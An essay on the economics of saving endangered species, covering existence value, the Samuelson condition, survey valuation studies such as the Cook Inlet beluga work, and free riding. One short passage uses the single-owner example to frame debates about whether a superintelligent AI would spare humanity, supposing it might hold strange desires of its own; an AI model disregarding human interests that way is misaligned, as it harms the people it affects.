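# Saving a Species: Many Small Valuations Compared with One Powerful Agent's Slight Preference

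## Existence value, public goods and the question of a single holder

Existence value is what a person would give up for a thing to exist, apart from any use of it. Someone who will never see a snow leopard may still be willing to pay a few dollars to help the species survive. Economists count that willingness as a benefit of conservation. They add it up over everyone who has it and compare the total with the cost of protection. The total can be large even when each person cares very little. Governments then raise the money through taxes, or impose the cost through laws, because many people would otherwise let others pay.

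This reasoning relies on many people each valuing the species a little. It is much less clear what happens when a single agent that cares only slightly about the species controls all the resources and nobody else's preferences have any effect. This case also matters outside conservation because people often cite how humans treat endangered animals when they argue about how a very powerful AI would treat humanity.

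### Krutilla's argument

In the early twentieth century, American defenders of nature split into two camps, and neither had room for existence value in its politics. Gifford Pinchot, who ran the federal forest service, wanted to manage forests for the greatest good of the greatest number. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, thought that wild things had a worth of their own, and wrote of rattlesnakes that "they are good for themselves". The two fought over San Francisco's plan to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite, which the city carried out. As Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, Pinchot admitted that the valley was beautiful but gave such feelings no role in public decisions.

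The ecologist Aldo Leopold, a generation later, doubted that economics could ever do better. He thought perhaps 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. When one of the others came under threat, he wrote, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". His example was songbirds, whose defenders had produced shaky evidence that insects would overrun humanity without them.

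John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, admired Leopold but disagreed that economics could not register a love of wildflowers. He thought that love was itself an economic value. In a 1958 book on river development, he and Otto Eckstein had counted electricity, flood control and navigation, but treated the beauty of a wild canyon as something additional to economic efficiency. His article "Conservation Reconsidered", published in the *American Economic Review* in 1967, brought wilderness into the calculation. On this view, the costs of a dam include the lost canyon as well as concrete and labour, and the loss falls on anyone who would rather have had the canyon. Krutilla wrote that the preservation of a unique ecosystem was "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". He had in mind people who valued the "mere existence" of biological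 variety and felt poorer when a species died out, whether or not they would ever have seen it.

Krutilla also gave two reasons to lean towards preservation. First, a society that dams a canyon cannot get it back, so preserving it keeps the choice open. Extinction is at least as final. Second, industry is good at finding substitutes for scarce raw materials, but markets supply too little unspoiled nature, and he thought demand for it was rising.

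The name "existence value" came later. Economists also use the terms "passive use value" and "stewardship value", and Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, treats the terms as names for the same idea.

### Willingness to pay, and how researchers find it

Economists express this kind of caring as willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. For a loss, they can instead use the least a person would accept in compensation. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) note in *Contingent Valuation* that the choice between the two measures depends on who initially has the right to the thing. One person may want to save the species out of religious duty and another because the animal is pretty, but an economist records only the amount.

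The amount a person offers to save a species depends on their means as well as on how much they care. A cleaner and a billionaire may both offer $10 for the snow leopard, but it would be odd to conclude that they care equally.

Economists prefer to infer such amounts from what people do, such as what visitors spend on travelling to a park. But Whitehead points out in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that this approach often misses part of the value. Someone who cares about a species but stays at home does not appear in the data. Researchers therefore ask people directly, in stated-preference surveys. A guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, describes the two main formats. In contingent valuation, respondents value a good as a whole, such as a beach. In a discrete choice experiment, they choose between alternatives that differ in several attributes,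 so that researchers can work out what each attribute is worth to them.

In a contingent valuation survey on a threatened species, an interviewer might describe the animal and its situation, a government plan to save it, and the agency that would carry out the plan. The interviewer then explains how people would pay, typically through a tax, and asks whether the respondent would vote for the plan at a given price, perhaps $10 per household. The interviewer also asks whether the respondent believed the scenario and collects facts such as income and age. Because different respondents face different prices, researchers can see how support falls as the price rises, and estimate from this how willingness to pay varies across the population.

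The survey question specifies a tax because, if payment were voluntary, a respondent could say yes to help the plan along and later decline to contribute. Carson and the economist Theodore Groves showed that a yes-or-no question gives people the same incentives as a binding ballot, provided they think that the government may act on the answers, that it could make them pay, and that the offer does not affect later offers.

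The best-known use of contingent valuation followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989. Alaska commissioned a survey to estimate what Americans would pay to prevent a similar spill, and the total was about $3 billion. Another team put the direct loss from spoiled recreation trips at $4 million, so nearly all of the measured damage reflected the concern of people who would never have gone there. Carson led the Alaska study and has defended the method ever since, which is a reason for some caution. Exxon-funded researchers concluded that the method was unreliable. A government panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow then gave it guarded support, finding that well-conducted studies could give a court a starting point for assessing damages.

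### Why a species' survival is a public good

The survival of a species is what economists call a public good, because one person's benefit from it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. One person's satisfaction in knowing that snow leopards exist doesn't reduce anyone else's. A zoo can charge people to look at a snow leopard, but no one can charge them for the species' survival. A loaf of bread, by contrast, feeds only whoever eats it, and the baker can withhold it until the customer pays. Carson calls passive use the "quintessential pure public good".

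Some of what a species provides is private. Hunters sell its meat and tour operators sell jeep trips to see it, but nobody can sell its existence.

While a loaf is worth baking if one buyer values it above its cost, a species can be worth saving even though no single person values it at anything near the cost, because everyone who cares enjoys the same survival at once. Some critics of contingent valuation distrust the very large totals that come from multiplying a few dollars by a nation's population. Carson and colleagues reply that the multiplication has nothing to do with surveys, because the value of a public good is the sum of its values to the people who can enjoy it. The Samuelson condition, a rule for how much of a public good to supply, starts from that sum.

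It also means that private owners will tend to protect too little. A landowner who keeps a forest standing for the sake of a rare owl bears the whole cost and cannot charge the strangers who value it, so has a reason to cut the trees. Krutilla made this point in 1967, and Fisher took it up in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), noting that economists who studied dams and logging had written almost nothing about the cost of destroying natural areas.

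### A million people and one owner

Suppose a society has one million people with $100,000 each, or $100 billion in total. A species will die out unless somebody spends $1 million on it. The species is of no use to anyone, and saving it brings no other benefit. Each person would give up at most $10, one ten-thousandth of their wealth, for it to survive. Assume that these valuations are exactly right, which sets aside doubts about surveys.

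The valuations sum to $10 million, ten times the cost of saving the species. If everyone pays $1, the species survives and each person gets something they value at $10. No individual would pay the full $1 million alone, and none could, since each has only $100,000. The species' survival therefore depends on whether the society manages to collect $1 from each person.

Suppose instead that one agent holds the whole $100 billion and its preference alone decides. If this agent cares about the species, in some sense, just as slightly as each of the million people did, does the species survive?

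Whether the species survives depends only on the meaning of "in some sense". If "just as slightly" means the same number of dollars, the agent would pay $10. The cost is 100,000 times higher, so the species dies. If it means the same share of resources, the agent would pay one ten-thousandth of $100 billion, or $10 million, which is more than enough to save the species.

Both readings have some merit. Willingness to pay is an amount of money, and on that measure an agent that offers $10 matches each of the million people exactly. But $10 is a far smaller sacrifice for an agent with $100 billion than for a person with $100,000. In proportion, it is as if the person had offered a thousandth of a cent, and someone who offered that little would hardly count as caring at all. The share reading avoids this result, but it assumes that the amount an agent would give to a minor concern grows in proportion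 to its wealth. An agent could easily have other uses for nearly all of the extra money.

The species survives if the agent would give up $1 million, or one part in 100,000 of what it owns. That is a tenth of the share that each ordinary person would have given, so if we measure preferences by share of wealth, the agent's could be much weaker than a human's and still be enough. If we measure them in dollars, the agent's would have to be 100,000 times stronger.

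The puzzle comes largely from arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Some people hope that such a system would keep humans around much as humans keep pandas, out of mild goodwill and using few resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes this goodwill as the fraction of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. His exchange with Nate Soares, who is sceptical, appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* (If Anyone Builds It), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky object that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own, and that even the human wish to preserve nature is patchy, since it favours pandas over the giant earwig.

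Another answer is that pandas have survived in a world of many people with different values, where those who care strongly can campaign and the rest can vote for a small tax. Nobody has shown that a single mind with a mild liking for pandas would also have saved them. Comparing the million people with the lone owner is a way to test whether it would.

### What explains protection and what justifies it

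Arguments of this sort tend to confuse what explains a species' protection, meaning the motives, laws and payments that kept it alive, with what justifies it, meaning why protection was worth its cost or was the right thing to do. The $10 million total bears on justification, because it means the species is worth more to the million people than it costs to protect. But they could agree on every figure and still let the species die out by not paying.

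Krutilla himself was mostly concerned with justification. In a short article for his institute's magazine, he complained that public agencies followed the majority, and argued that they should provide for tastes in proportion both to how many people have them and to how strongly they feel (Krutilla, 1967). Otherwise, he argued, rare landscapes would disappear one by one as each decision went to the popular option. If the example changed so that 400,000 of the people would pay $25 each and the other 600,000 nothing, the total would still be $10 million and the species would still be worth saving by Krutilla's standard, but a vote on a $1 tax would fail.

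Not everyone accepts that existence value belongs in the justification. Carson and colleagues imagine a choice between a coal mine and a wildlife sanctuary closed to all visitors. Some people would value the sanctuary's benefits at zero because nobody uses it. Others would count the benefits but deny that money can measure them, and would leave the decision to politics or experts. Carson and colleagues would measure the benefits in money and weigh them against the coal.

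A justification sometimes helps bring about what it justifies. Alaska showed Exxon its $3 billion estimate, and the two sides then settled for roughly that amount, including about $2 billion that Exxon spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of the spill-prevention plan described in the survey. The estimate was at most one cause among several, since a trial would also have depended on whether maritime law capped Exxon's liability. In Leopold's songbird story, people defended the birds because they loved them, but the reason they gave was that the birds controlled insects.

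With a single holder, the species survives if the holder wants it to and has the means, and nobody needs to collect money from anyone else. That is a simple explanation, but it doesn't make the outcome any easier to justify. Other beings may care a great deal whether the species survives, and the animals themselves have a stake in it, but if they own nothing, their willingness to pay is zero.

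## Adding up many small valuations

Each of the million people in the example values the species at $10, for a total of $10 million, and saving it costs $1 million. In a real case, an economist has to estimate the $10 from a survey and decide whose valuations to count. That decision often changes the answer more than anything in the survey does.

### The Samuelson condition

The rule for adding valuations takes its name from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954. For a society of n people, it is:

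MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

A person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of other spending they would give up for one more unit of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of other spending the society must give up to produce that unit. In dollars, the sum of everyone's MRS is their combined marginal willingness to pay, and the MRT is the marginal cost. As long as the combined willingness to pay is larger, the society could supply more of the good and share the cost so that everybody gained. It should stop when the two are equal.

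"One more unit" of a species' survival could mean one more percentage point of survival chance. Suppose each person's $10 is the value of certain survival over certain extinction, and each point is worth the same, 10 cents. A million people then value each point at $100,000. The society should keep buying points until the next one costs more than that, even if this leaves the species with only a 97 per cent chance of survival. If the only choice is between a $1 million rescue and nothing, the society just compares the total valuation of $10 million with the $1 million cost.

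To find the demand for a private good such as bread at $3 a loaf, a baker adds up the loaves each customer would buy. Everybody shares the same quantity of a species, so an economist adds up the dollar values people place on it instead. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, describes this as adding demand curves vertically instead of horizontally. The same formula works for bread because, as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains, nobody else places any value on the loaf you eat, so every term in the sum is zero except yours.

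Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. The economist Howard Bowen had already published the vertical diagram in 1943.

Taxes discourage some work and trade, so raising a dollar costs a society more than a dollar. Loomis (2000), in *Vertically Summing Public Good Demand Curves*, therefore multiplies the cost side by the "marginal cost of public funds", the full cost of raising one more dollar. Moore, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Noah’s Ark in a Warming World*, cite an estimate that this adds between 4 and 53 per cent to the cost. The $1 million rescue would then cost at most $1.53 million, which would not change the result in the example but could in a closer case.

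The sum can also depend on who has the money, in which case there is no single correct total until somebody settles the distribution. Bergstrom imagines two people, Claude and Dorothy. Claude values the public good twice as much as Dorothy would with the same private spending. If they have equal private incomes, the best amount of the public good uses 60 per cent of their joint wealth. The figure rises towards two thirds as more of the remaining wealth goes to Claude, and falls towards half as more goes to Dorothy. The distribution doesn't matter if everyone has the same tastes and each person's valuation rises in proportion to their private spending, because moving $1,000 from one person to another then lowers one valuation by exactly as much as it raises the other.

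### The Cook Inlet beluga whale

The beluga population of Cook Inlet, beside Anchorage, Alaska, fell from about 1,300 in 1979 to about 331, and the US government listed it as endangered in 2008. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency responsible for the belugas, wrote and adopted a 50-year recovery plan with an estimated cost of $73 million in 2013 dollars. In *Aggregating Social Benefits of Endangered Species Protection* (2023), Lew, an economist at NMFS, analysed a survey of Alaskan households to find out whether recovery was worth that much to the public.

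The survey went to 4,200 randomly chosen households in 2013, with a $5 payment enclosed. Each respondent answered four questions, each with three options. One option was always to do nothing more, at no cost, which left the whales endangered with a 25 per cent risk of extinction by 2112. The other two lowered the risk, in some cases to below 1 per cent, and sometimes took the whales off the endangered list. These cost the household between $10 and $350, which some respondents were asked to pay once and others every year for five or ten years. People marked the option they liked best and the one they liked least.

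Lew then fitted a statistical model that scores each option. The score rises with a lower extinction risk and a better legal status, and falls with cost. The weights on these factors are the ones that best reproduce people's choices. Dividing the points that full recovery adds by the points that each dollar of cost subtracts gives the value of recovery in dollars.

Households returned 1,747 surveys. Lew left out 134 people who skipped the choices or marked the same option as best and worst, and 297 who strongly objected to the way the survey asked them to pay, leaving 1,316. Among the people who answered, 19 per cent had no more than a high-school diploma, compared with 38 per cent of Alaskan adults. Many seemed to ignore the extinction risk when choosing. In one version of the model, the chance that a respondent considered it at all was only 54 per cent.

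Lew corrected for these problems in different ways and got estimates from $221 to $409 per household. Alaska had 251,899 households. The totals below leave out a basic model that fitted the answers less well.

| Corrections made | Value per household | Households counted | Total for Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored features, unsure answers | $409 | All | $103.0 million |
| Ignored features, unsure answers | $409 | 33.5 per cent | $34.5 million |
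| The same, plus who chose to reply | $395 | All | $99.4 million |
| The same, plus education | $221 | All | $55.7 million |

The 33.5 per cent is the share of households reached by the survey that ended up in the analysis. Counting only that share assumes that everyone who threw the survey away cares nothing about the whales, which is cautious and probably too harsh, since people ignore surveys for many reasons. This assumption lowers the total from well above the $73 million cost to less than half that cost, without changing any survey answers. Correcting for education has nearly as large an effect. The margin of error on the $55.7 million runs from $29.5 million to $81.1 million, so that model can't establish whether Alaskans value recovery at more than its cost.

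There are other reasons to treat the household figures as approximate. Lew's models imply that people discounted future payments at more than 400 per cent a year, so that a dollar due next year was worth about 19 cents to them today. Perhaps many respondents looked at the yearly price and hardly noticed how many years they would be paying it. Lew also acknowledges that a choice among three options leaves room for strategic answers, unlike a yes-or-no vote. The survey named NMFS as its sponsor partly so that respondents would believe their answers could affect policy. But NMFS said, in a reply to public comments printed in its *Appendix*, that it had not designed the study for any specific management decision.

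The $409 is not purely existence value either. Rosen (2023) reports in *Study says recovery of Cook Inlet belugas is seen as economically valuable* that local sightseers and tourists love the whales. Someone who watches them from the shore gets some use out of them.

### Adding the other states

Economists call the people whose valuations are added up the "extent of the market." Lew argues that for the belugas it should extend beyond Alaska, because the federal government protects the whales on behalf of all Americans. But the survey did not include anyone in the other states.

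Lew therefore assumed that 99 per cent of households in every other state would pay nothing, and that the remaining 1 per cent would pay as much as the average Alaskan household. Lew then added states in order of distance, starting with Washington and Oregon. The two Alaska totals that had fallen short of $73 million both passed it once Lew had added the eight nearest states, and kept rising after that.

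The lower of the two was $38.5 million short. At $409 each, about 94,000 households would make up the difference, fewer than one American household in a thousand. Lew's assumption of 1 per cent is a guess, but it looks low. It implies an average one-time value of about $4 per household outside Alaska, while national surveys that Lew helped to run found average values of $65 to $90 per household per year for recovering other endangered whales.

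Lew also compared the belugas with those other whales by converting the Alaskan figures to yearly amounts. The results, $30 to $54, were mostly lower than those for the other species. The conversion used a discount rate of 7 per cent, which is common in federal analyses. The respondents' own choices implied rates above 400 per cent, which would make the yearly amounts several times larger, so it is hard to conclude much from the comparison.

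### How valuation falls with distance

Loomis had tested the effect of distance directly, using four surveys on six wildlife programmes in the western United States, including owls, wetlands and a plan to bring back salmon by removing two dams on the Elwha River in Washington State. In the salmon survey, people in Washington and across the country said whether they would vote for the plan if it raised their federal taxes by a given amount every year for ten years. Loomis then estimated how willingness to pay changed with the distance between a person's home and the habitat.

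Households' valuations fell with distance in every case. The steepest fall was for the Mexican spotted owl, which was worth almost nothing to households more than 1,500 miles away. For the other programmes, distant households typically valued protection about half as much as local ones did, and households 2,500 miles away still valued it at nearly 40 per cent of the local figure. Loomis also checked whether valuations for the salmon dropped suddenly at the Washington state line and found no significant drop.

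If households outside a species' home state value it only slightly less than those inside, most of the total value comes from outside the state, because most people live there. The four states where the Mexican spotted owl lives hold about 4 per cent of Americans. If people in those states valued a species at $100 and everyone else at $50, the four states would account for less than 8 per cent of the total. For the salmon, Washington's share was about $74 million of nearly $1.6 billion, or less than 5 per cent. On average across the programmes, the home state or states accounted for 13 per cent of the national benefit.

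Some critics of the Endangered Species Act wanted to leave protection to the states. Loomis concluded that a state comparing only its own residents' benefits with the cost would protect too little. The same reasoning applies to a country, since people abroad also value its species.

The 13 per cent figure is uncertain. Loomis tried a straight line, where each extra mile lowers valuation by the same amount, and a logarithmic curve, where valuation falls quickly near the habitat and then levels off. The logarithmic curves had such wide margins of error that, for some programmes, the home state's share could have been anything up to 100 per cent. A smooth curve can also be the wrong shape, because later research that Lew cites found scattered clusters of high and low values.

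Loomis worked with percentages of the local valuation partly to avoid the argument over whether people overstate their valuations in surveys. If everyone overstates by the same proportion, the percentages are still right. But someone in Boston who first hears of the Elwha River from the survey booklet could easily overstate by a larger proportion than someone who lives beside it.

### Thirty-six species against what the government spends

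Moore and colleagues collected 48 estimates of willingness to pay from 28 studies, covering 36 species protected under the Endangered Species Act. They multiplied each estimate by the number of households in the area the original study covered, and compared the result with average yearly federal and state spending on the species from 1993 to 2016.

For most species, the summed valuations were ten to a hundred times the spending. Moore and colleagues then repeated the calculation, counting only people who lived within the species' range or, for marine species, in nearby coastal counties. The valuations still exceeded the spending for about 90 per cent of the species. The main exceptions were salmon and their relatives, which receive a large share of the money. Chinook salmon alone received $4.5 billion over the period, 18 per cent of all the spending. People fish for them commercially and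 for sport.

This is good evidence that the public values these species at more than the government spends on them directly. It is much weaker evidence that protection is worth its full cost, because the Act also restricts what landowners and businesses can do, and nobody knows what that costs in total. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this. From the gap between the public's valuation and direct spending, they calculate that the hidden costs would have to be between ten and a thousand times the direct spending to outweigh the benefits.

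The gap could be smaller, though, depending on how respondents understood the payment schedule. Of the 48 estimates, 42 were yearly amounts. If the respondents thought like Lew's Alaskans, someone who agreed to $40 a year may have been picturing a single payment of about $40, and counting it as $40 every year would overstate the benefits considerably.

The 36 species are also the kind that attract researchers. They include one plant, three invertebrates and no amphibians. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) lists values in other surveys ranging from about $8 for the striped shiner, a small fish, to about $350 for a large increase in bald eagles, in 2006 dollars. A threatened snail may therefore not be valued as highly as the gray wolf.

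Adding the 36 totals also doesn't give the value of saving all 36 species, because each survey asked about its own species as though it were the only request. Carson explains that people usually value a good less when it comes later in a list, because they have already committed money to the goods before it. Although adding across people is sound for a public good, adding across species counts the same household budget repeatedly.

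### An error of one dollar

The United States has well over 100 million households, so an error of $1 per household adds more than $100 million to the error in the national total, which is more than the beluga plan costs. No survey is accurate to the dollar. Lew's $409, for example, has a margin of error from $295 to $520. If people who don't care at all feel a little awkward about admitting it, and their answers average 75 cents, that alone would make the national total large enough to justify the beluga plan.

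Multiplying a valuation by the number of people is correct for a public good, but it also multiplies any errors in the valuations, and the result depends heavily on the number of people. If everyone still values the $1 million species at $10, saving it is worth ten times the cost in a society of a million. In a society of 50,000, the total is only $500,000, so the species isn't worth saving even though each person values it just as much.

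When officials have no survey for a species, they sometimes predict its value from studies of others. Richardson and Loomis found that such predictions were off by 34 to 45 per cent on average. That is a serious error, but the choice of whose values to count can cause a much larger one. If a state's residents hold 13 per cent of the national benefit, counting only them divides the total by nearly eight. The economist V. Kerry Smith likewise wrote, in a 1993 passage that Loomis quotes, that definitions of the extent of the market probably affected the values more than any refinement of the figure per person.

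### People who would pay to be rid of the species

Nobody can opt out of a public good, even if they dislike it. A farmer who fears wolves has to live with them, just as someone who loves wolves does.

Suppose 900,000 of the million people would pay $10 each to keep the species, and the other 100,000 are herders who would each pay $90 to be rid of it. The supporters' valuations total $9 million and the herders' total minus $9 million, so the sum is zero and the rescue isn't worth spending a dollar on. If the economist records the herders' valuations as zero, the sum is $9 million and the rescue appears to be worth up to that amount. The Samuelson condition allows negative terms, so the herders' valuations belong in the sum as negative numbers.

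Surveys do find such people. Among the estimates that Moore and colleagues used, people living near the Steller sea lion had a negative willingness to pay for a larger population. Moore and colleagues attribute this to lost income, because the plan in that survey would have closed local fishing grounds. If an economist has already counted that income as a cost, subtracting the residents' negative valuations as well would count the loss twice.

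People's dislike of a species can also depend on its numbers. Carson suggests that people might welcome a modest increase in wolves but object to a much larger one. A survey about saving the last few wolves would not measure that objection.

Lew's study doesn't discuss opponents explicitly, but its model implies that they exist. Lew assumed that tastes for each improvement follow a bell curve, and the spread of each curve came out larger than its average, which means that roughly 16 per cent of people or more dislike the improvement. Some of these opponents may be real, such as Anchorage businesses worried about restrictions on the port, while others may exist only because a bell curve always extends below zero. Outside Alaska, Lew assumed that every household would pay either the Alaskan average or nothing, which leaves out opponents.

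### What the defenders of the surveys reply

Carson's main opponent has been the economist Jerry Hausman, who edited a volume of the research that Exxon sponsored after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In *From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) concluded that two more decades of work had not fixed contingent valuation. His most basic complaint is that respondents have no settled valuation to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

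Critics often add that people exaggerate because the money isn't real. Samuelson feared the opposite, that people would play down their interest in a public good and hope others would pay for it. Carson thinks both happen, depending on the survey. In experiments where researchers told people their answers would have no effect, the typical stated amount was 1.35 times what people paid when the money was real. Correcting for an exaggeration of that size would reduce the two higher Alaska totals for the belugas to about $76 million and $74 million, barely above the cost.

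Carson doubts that this result carries over to surveys that present a believable tax. He and his colleagues compared 616 survey results with estimates from actual behaviour, such as the cost of fishing trips, and the survey figures were on average 11 per cent lower. This is reassuring for surveys about things like fishing trips, but existence value can't be estimated from behaviour in this way. The closest test is to compare a survey with a real ballot, and in the few cases where researchers ran a survey with nearly the same wording as a ballot proposition, the results were close.

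Another old objection is that people name the same amount however much they are getting. In a well-known shopping-mall survey, respondents would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Carson points out that the survey also described each number as about 2 per cent or less of the bird population, so an ecologist might have answered the same way. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the population, people offered clearly more for the larger share. Carson also counted 30 studies in which the amount people offered did depend on the size of the good. But he concedes that it is hard to get separate values for each species when one programme protects several, as conservation programmes often do.

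Defenders of the surveys respond to the charge that people invent their answers by saying that shoppers are no more consistent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that some of the oddities researchers first found in these surveys also turn up in real markets. In one experiment, students failed a basic test of consistent valuation when the goods were coffee and pizza. This is a fair answer to anyone who trusts market prices and distrusts surveys. But a shopper who misjudges the value of a pizza loses only a few dollars, while an error in a survey's average valuation can be multiplied by 100 million when the valuations are added up.

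Whitehead (2013) also answered Hausman, whose review he considered selective, but claimed only that the debate was still open. Carson's last argument is that officials who leave existence value out of a calculation because they don't trust the surveys have in effect set it at zero, which he thinks is never likely to be right. Similarly, an analyst who limits the market to Alaska has in effect assigned a value of zero to every household in Oregon.

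## Turning valuations into payment: free riding, taxes and political coalitions

Households in the Cook Inlet beluga survey answered on the understanding that everyone would have to pay. If payment had been voluntary, each household would have been better off letting the others pay, and economists can estimate how far donations would have fallen short.

### What a million people would put in a collection box

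Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out the standard model of voluntary giving in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Each person splits their wealth between private spending and a gift to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody wants to change their own gift.

Suppose that n people each have wealth w, and that each person's satisfaction is:

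ln x + a ln G

Here x is the person's private spending, G is the total that everyone spends on the species, and a measures how much the person cares about it. Because of the logarithms, each extra dollar adds a little less benefit than the one before. If a is one ten-thousandth, someone with $100,000 and nobody to share the cost with would spend about $10 on the species.

A dollar moved from private spending to the species costs the giver 1/x in satisfaction and brings back a/G. People keep giving until the two are equal, which happens when G = ax. Since everyone is identical, each has w − G/n left for private spending. Putting that in place of x and solving for G gives:

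voluntary total = naw / (n + a)

The efficient total has to count the benefit to everybody. Under the Samuelson condition, the last dollar must be worth a dollar to all n people together, so G has to reach nax instead of ax. That gives:

efficient total = naw / (1 + a)

With a million people, $100,000 each and a = 1/10,000, the efficient total is about $10 million, while the voluntary total is about $10, or a thousandth of a cent per person. One person living alone would give only a tenth of a cent less than all million people together.

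Once the box holds $10, another dollar for the species is worth no more than a dollar to any one person, so no one adds it, even though it is worth about $1 million to all of them together. This happens without anyone being mean or confused. When n is 1, the two formulas are the same because a person alone cannot rely on others to pay.

The $10 total depends on the logarithmic formula, but the gap arises whenever people compare the cost of a gift only with their own benefit from it.

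### Who gives when some people are richer

In the model, each donor gives until G = ax, so donors with the same tastes end up with the same private spending. Anyone whose wealth is below that level gives nothing.

Suppose one of the million people has $200,000 and the rest still have $100,000 each. The richest person gives $20. The others would have stopped giving once the total reached $10, so they give nothing. A second person would give only if they had more than $199,980.

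*Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire 1993) describes a way to find who will give nothing, even when tastes differ. Each person has a stopping point, the amount others would have to give before that person gave nothing. In the formula above, it is *a* times the person's wealth. People are ranked from the highest stopping point to the lowest, and the person at the top always gives. Going down the list, if the people above someone would give at least that person's stopping point on their own, that person is a free rider, and so is everyone further down. A teacher with $50,000 who cares ten times as much as the others has a stopping point of $50, and so ranks above the person with $200,000.

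Moving money between people who already give doesn't change the total they give, provided nobody loses more than they were giving. If two donors each give $500 to a reserve and one hands the other $100, the donor who handed over the money will give $400 and the other $600. But Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which moving money from people who give nothing to someone who does give can leave everybody better off, including the people who hand over the money.

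Suppose the million people are equally rich again and each gives $1 to the same neighbour, who now has about $1.1 million and spends about $110 of it on the species. Total spending on the species rises from $10 to $110, which by the formula is worth about $24 to each person who gave up a dollar. They all gain, even though the neighbour keeps 99.99 per cent of the money.

If the people could organise that transfer, of course, they could also send the dollars straight to the species. The increase would then be worth about $115 to each of them. (These amounts are higher than the $10 in the fixed-cost example because the logarithm makes the first dollars spent on a species extremely valuable.)

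### How much people really give

Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) shows that, in a model of voluntary giving, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, and eventually only the richest give. Andreoni points out that real charity looks nothing like this.

*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) quotes figures Andreoni used, which show that more than 85 per cent of American households gave to charity. The average gift in 1971 was over $200 per household, from $70 in the poorest quarter to $350 in the richest. In the model, donors care only about the total, so an extra dollar of government money also replaces almost a dollar of private giving. The studies Andreoni cited found that private giving fell by 5 to 28 cents, and he concluded that the model had little predictive power.

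In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni proposed that people also give for the "warm glow" of giving, or out of guilt or social pressure. These motives remain when somebody else pays.

Chung keeps the assumption of altruism but drops the assumption that there is only one good cause. If one person cares most about owls and another about newspapers, each gives to their favourite because they can't rely on the other to fund it. Giving then stays widespread even in a very large society, as long as the number of causes grows with the population. This fits conservation fairly well, since there are separate charities for birds, bats and gorillas. But a species that is nobody's favourite gains little from this, and thousands of people who share a favourite can still free ride on each other.

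Neither explanation implies that people give nearly as much as they say a species is worth. In the early 1990s the economists Kalle Seip and Jon Strand asked 101 Norwegians in interviews whether they would pay 200 kroner to join a well-known environmental organisation. Sixty-four said yes. Seip and Strand then had letters sent to those 64 inviting them to join at that price, and six paid.

The 58 people had not necessarily lied about caring, because free riding could produce the same result. Saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing, and a person who cares about nature can still hope that others will pay the organisation's bills. Some probably forgot, or thought 200 kroner was too much once they saw it in writing. The study doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

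A few years later, Patricia Champ and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They asked one group to donate real money to remove old dirt roads near the North Rim of the Grand Canyon, and asked another group whether they would donate. Far more people agreed to the hypothetical donation than to the real one. The gap largely closed when the researchers counted only the hypothetical donors who said they were very certain of their answer. So some of the gap came from people who were unsure, which free riding alone does not explain.

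Carson found a close match between tax surveys and real ballots. This is expected under the theory, since a voter who supports a tax knows that the neighbours will have to pay it too.

### Giving people their money back

Organisers can reduce free riding by setting a target and refunding the money if the appeal misses it. Suppose all one million people pledge $1 towards the $1 million rescue. If one person withdraws, the total is $999,999, the organisers refund every pledge and the species dies out. The person who withdrew saved $1 but lost something worth $10. So nobody wants to withdraw, and the appeal succeeds without compulsion.

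There is still an equilibrium in which nobody pledges, because a single pledge would not reach the target. But with the refund, a person who pledges to a failed appeal loses nothing. Economic theorists have shown that, under stricter assumptions about how rational people behave, only the equilibria in which the good is funded remain.

A million people are harder to coordinate than this suggests. If half of them never hear about the appeal, the others have to pledge $2 each. If nine in ten ignore it, the remaining 100,000 have to pledge $10 each, which is all the species is worth to them. Nobody knows beforehand how many others will pledge. If people expect the appeal to beat its target comfortably, any one of them can drop out without affecting the outcome, and free riding comes back.

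Donors must also believe that the organisers will refund their money if the target is missed. A conservation charity that raises $900,000 of its $1 million target will be tempted to spend the money on a smaller reserve. That may be the right choice, since protecting part of a habitat often gives a species some chance of survival, but donors who expect it have no reason to think their own dollar will be decisive. Refunds work best when the cost can't be divided, as when a landowner will sell only the whole plot.

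### Making everyone pay

A compulsory tax of $1 a person prevents free riding by removing the choice of whether to pay. People who would never have put $1 in the box can sensibly vote for the tax, because the vote decides whether to collect a million dollars, not only their own.

A government could also subsidize voluntary gifts. In the million-person model, it would have to add $999,999 to every dollar donated for people to give the efficient amount, since each giver receives only a millionth of the total benefit. Tax relief on donations is such a subsidy at a far lower rate. The government would still have to raise the matching money through taxes.

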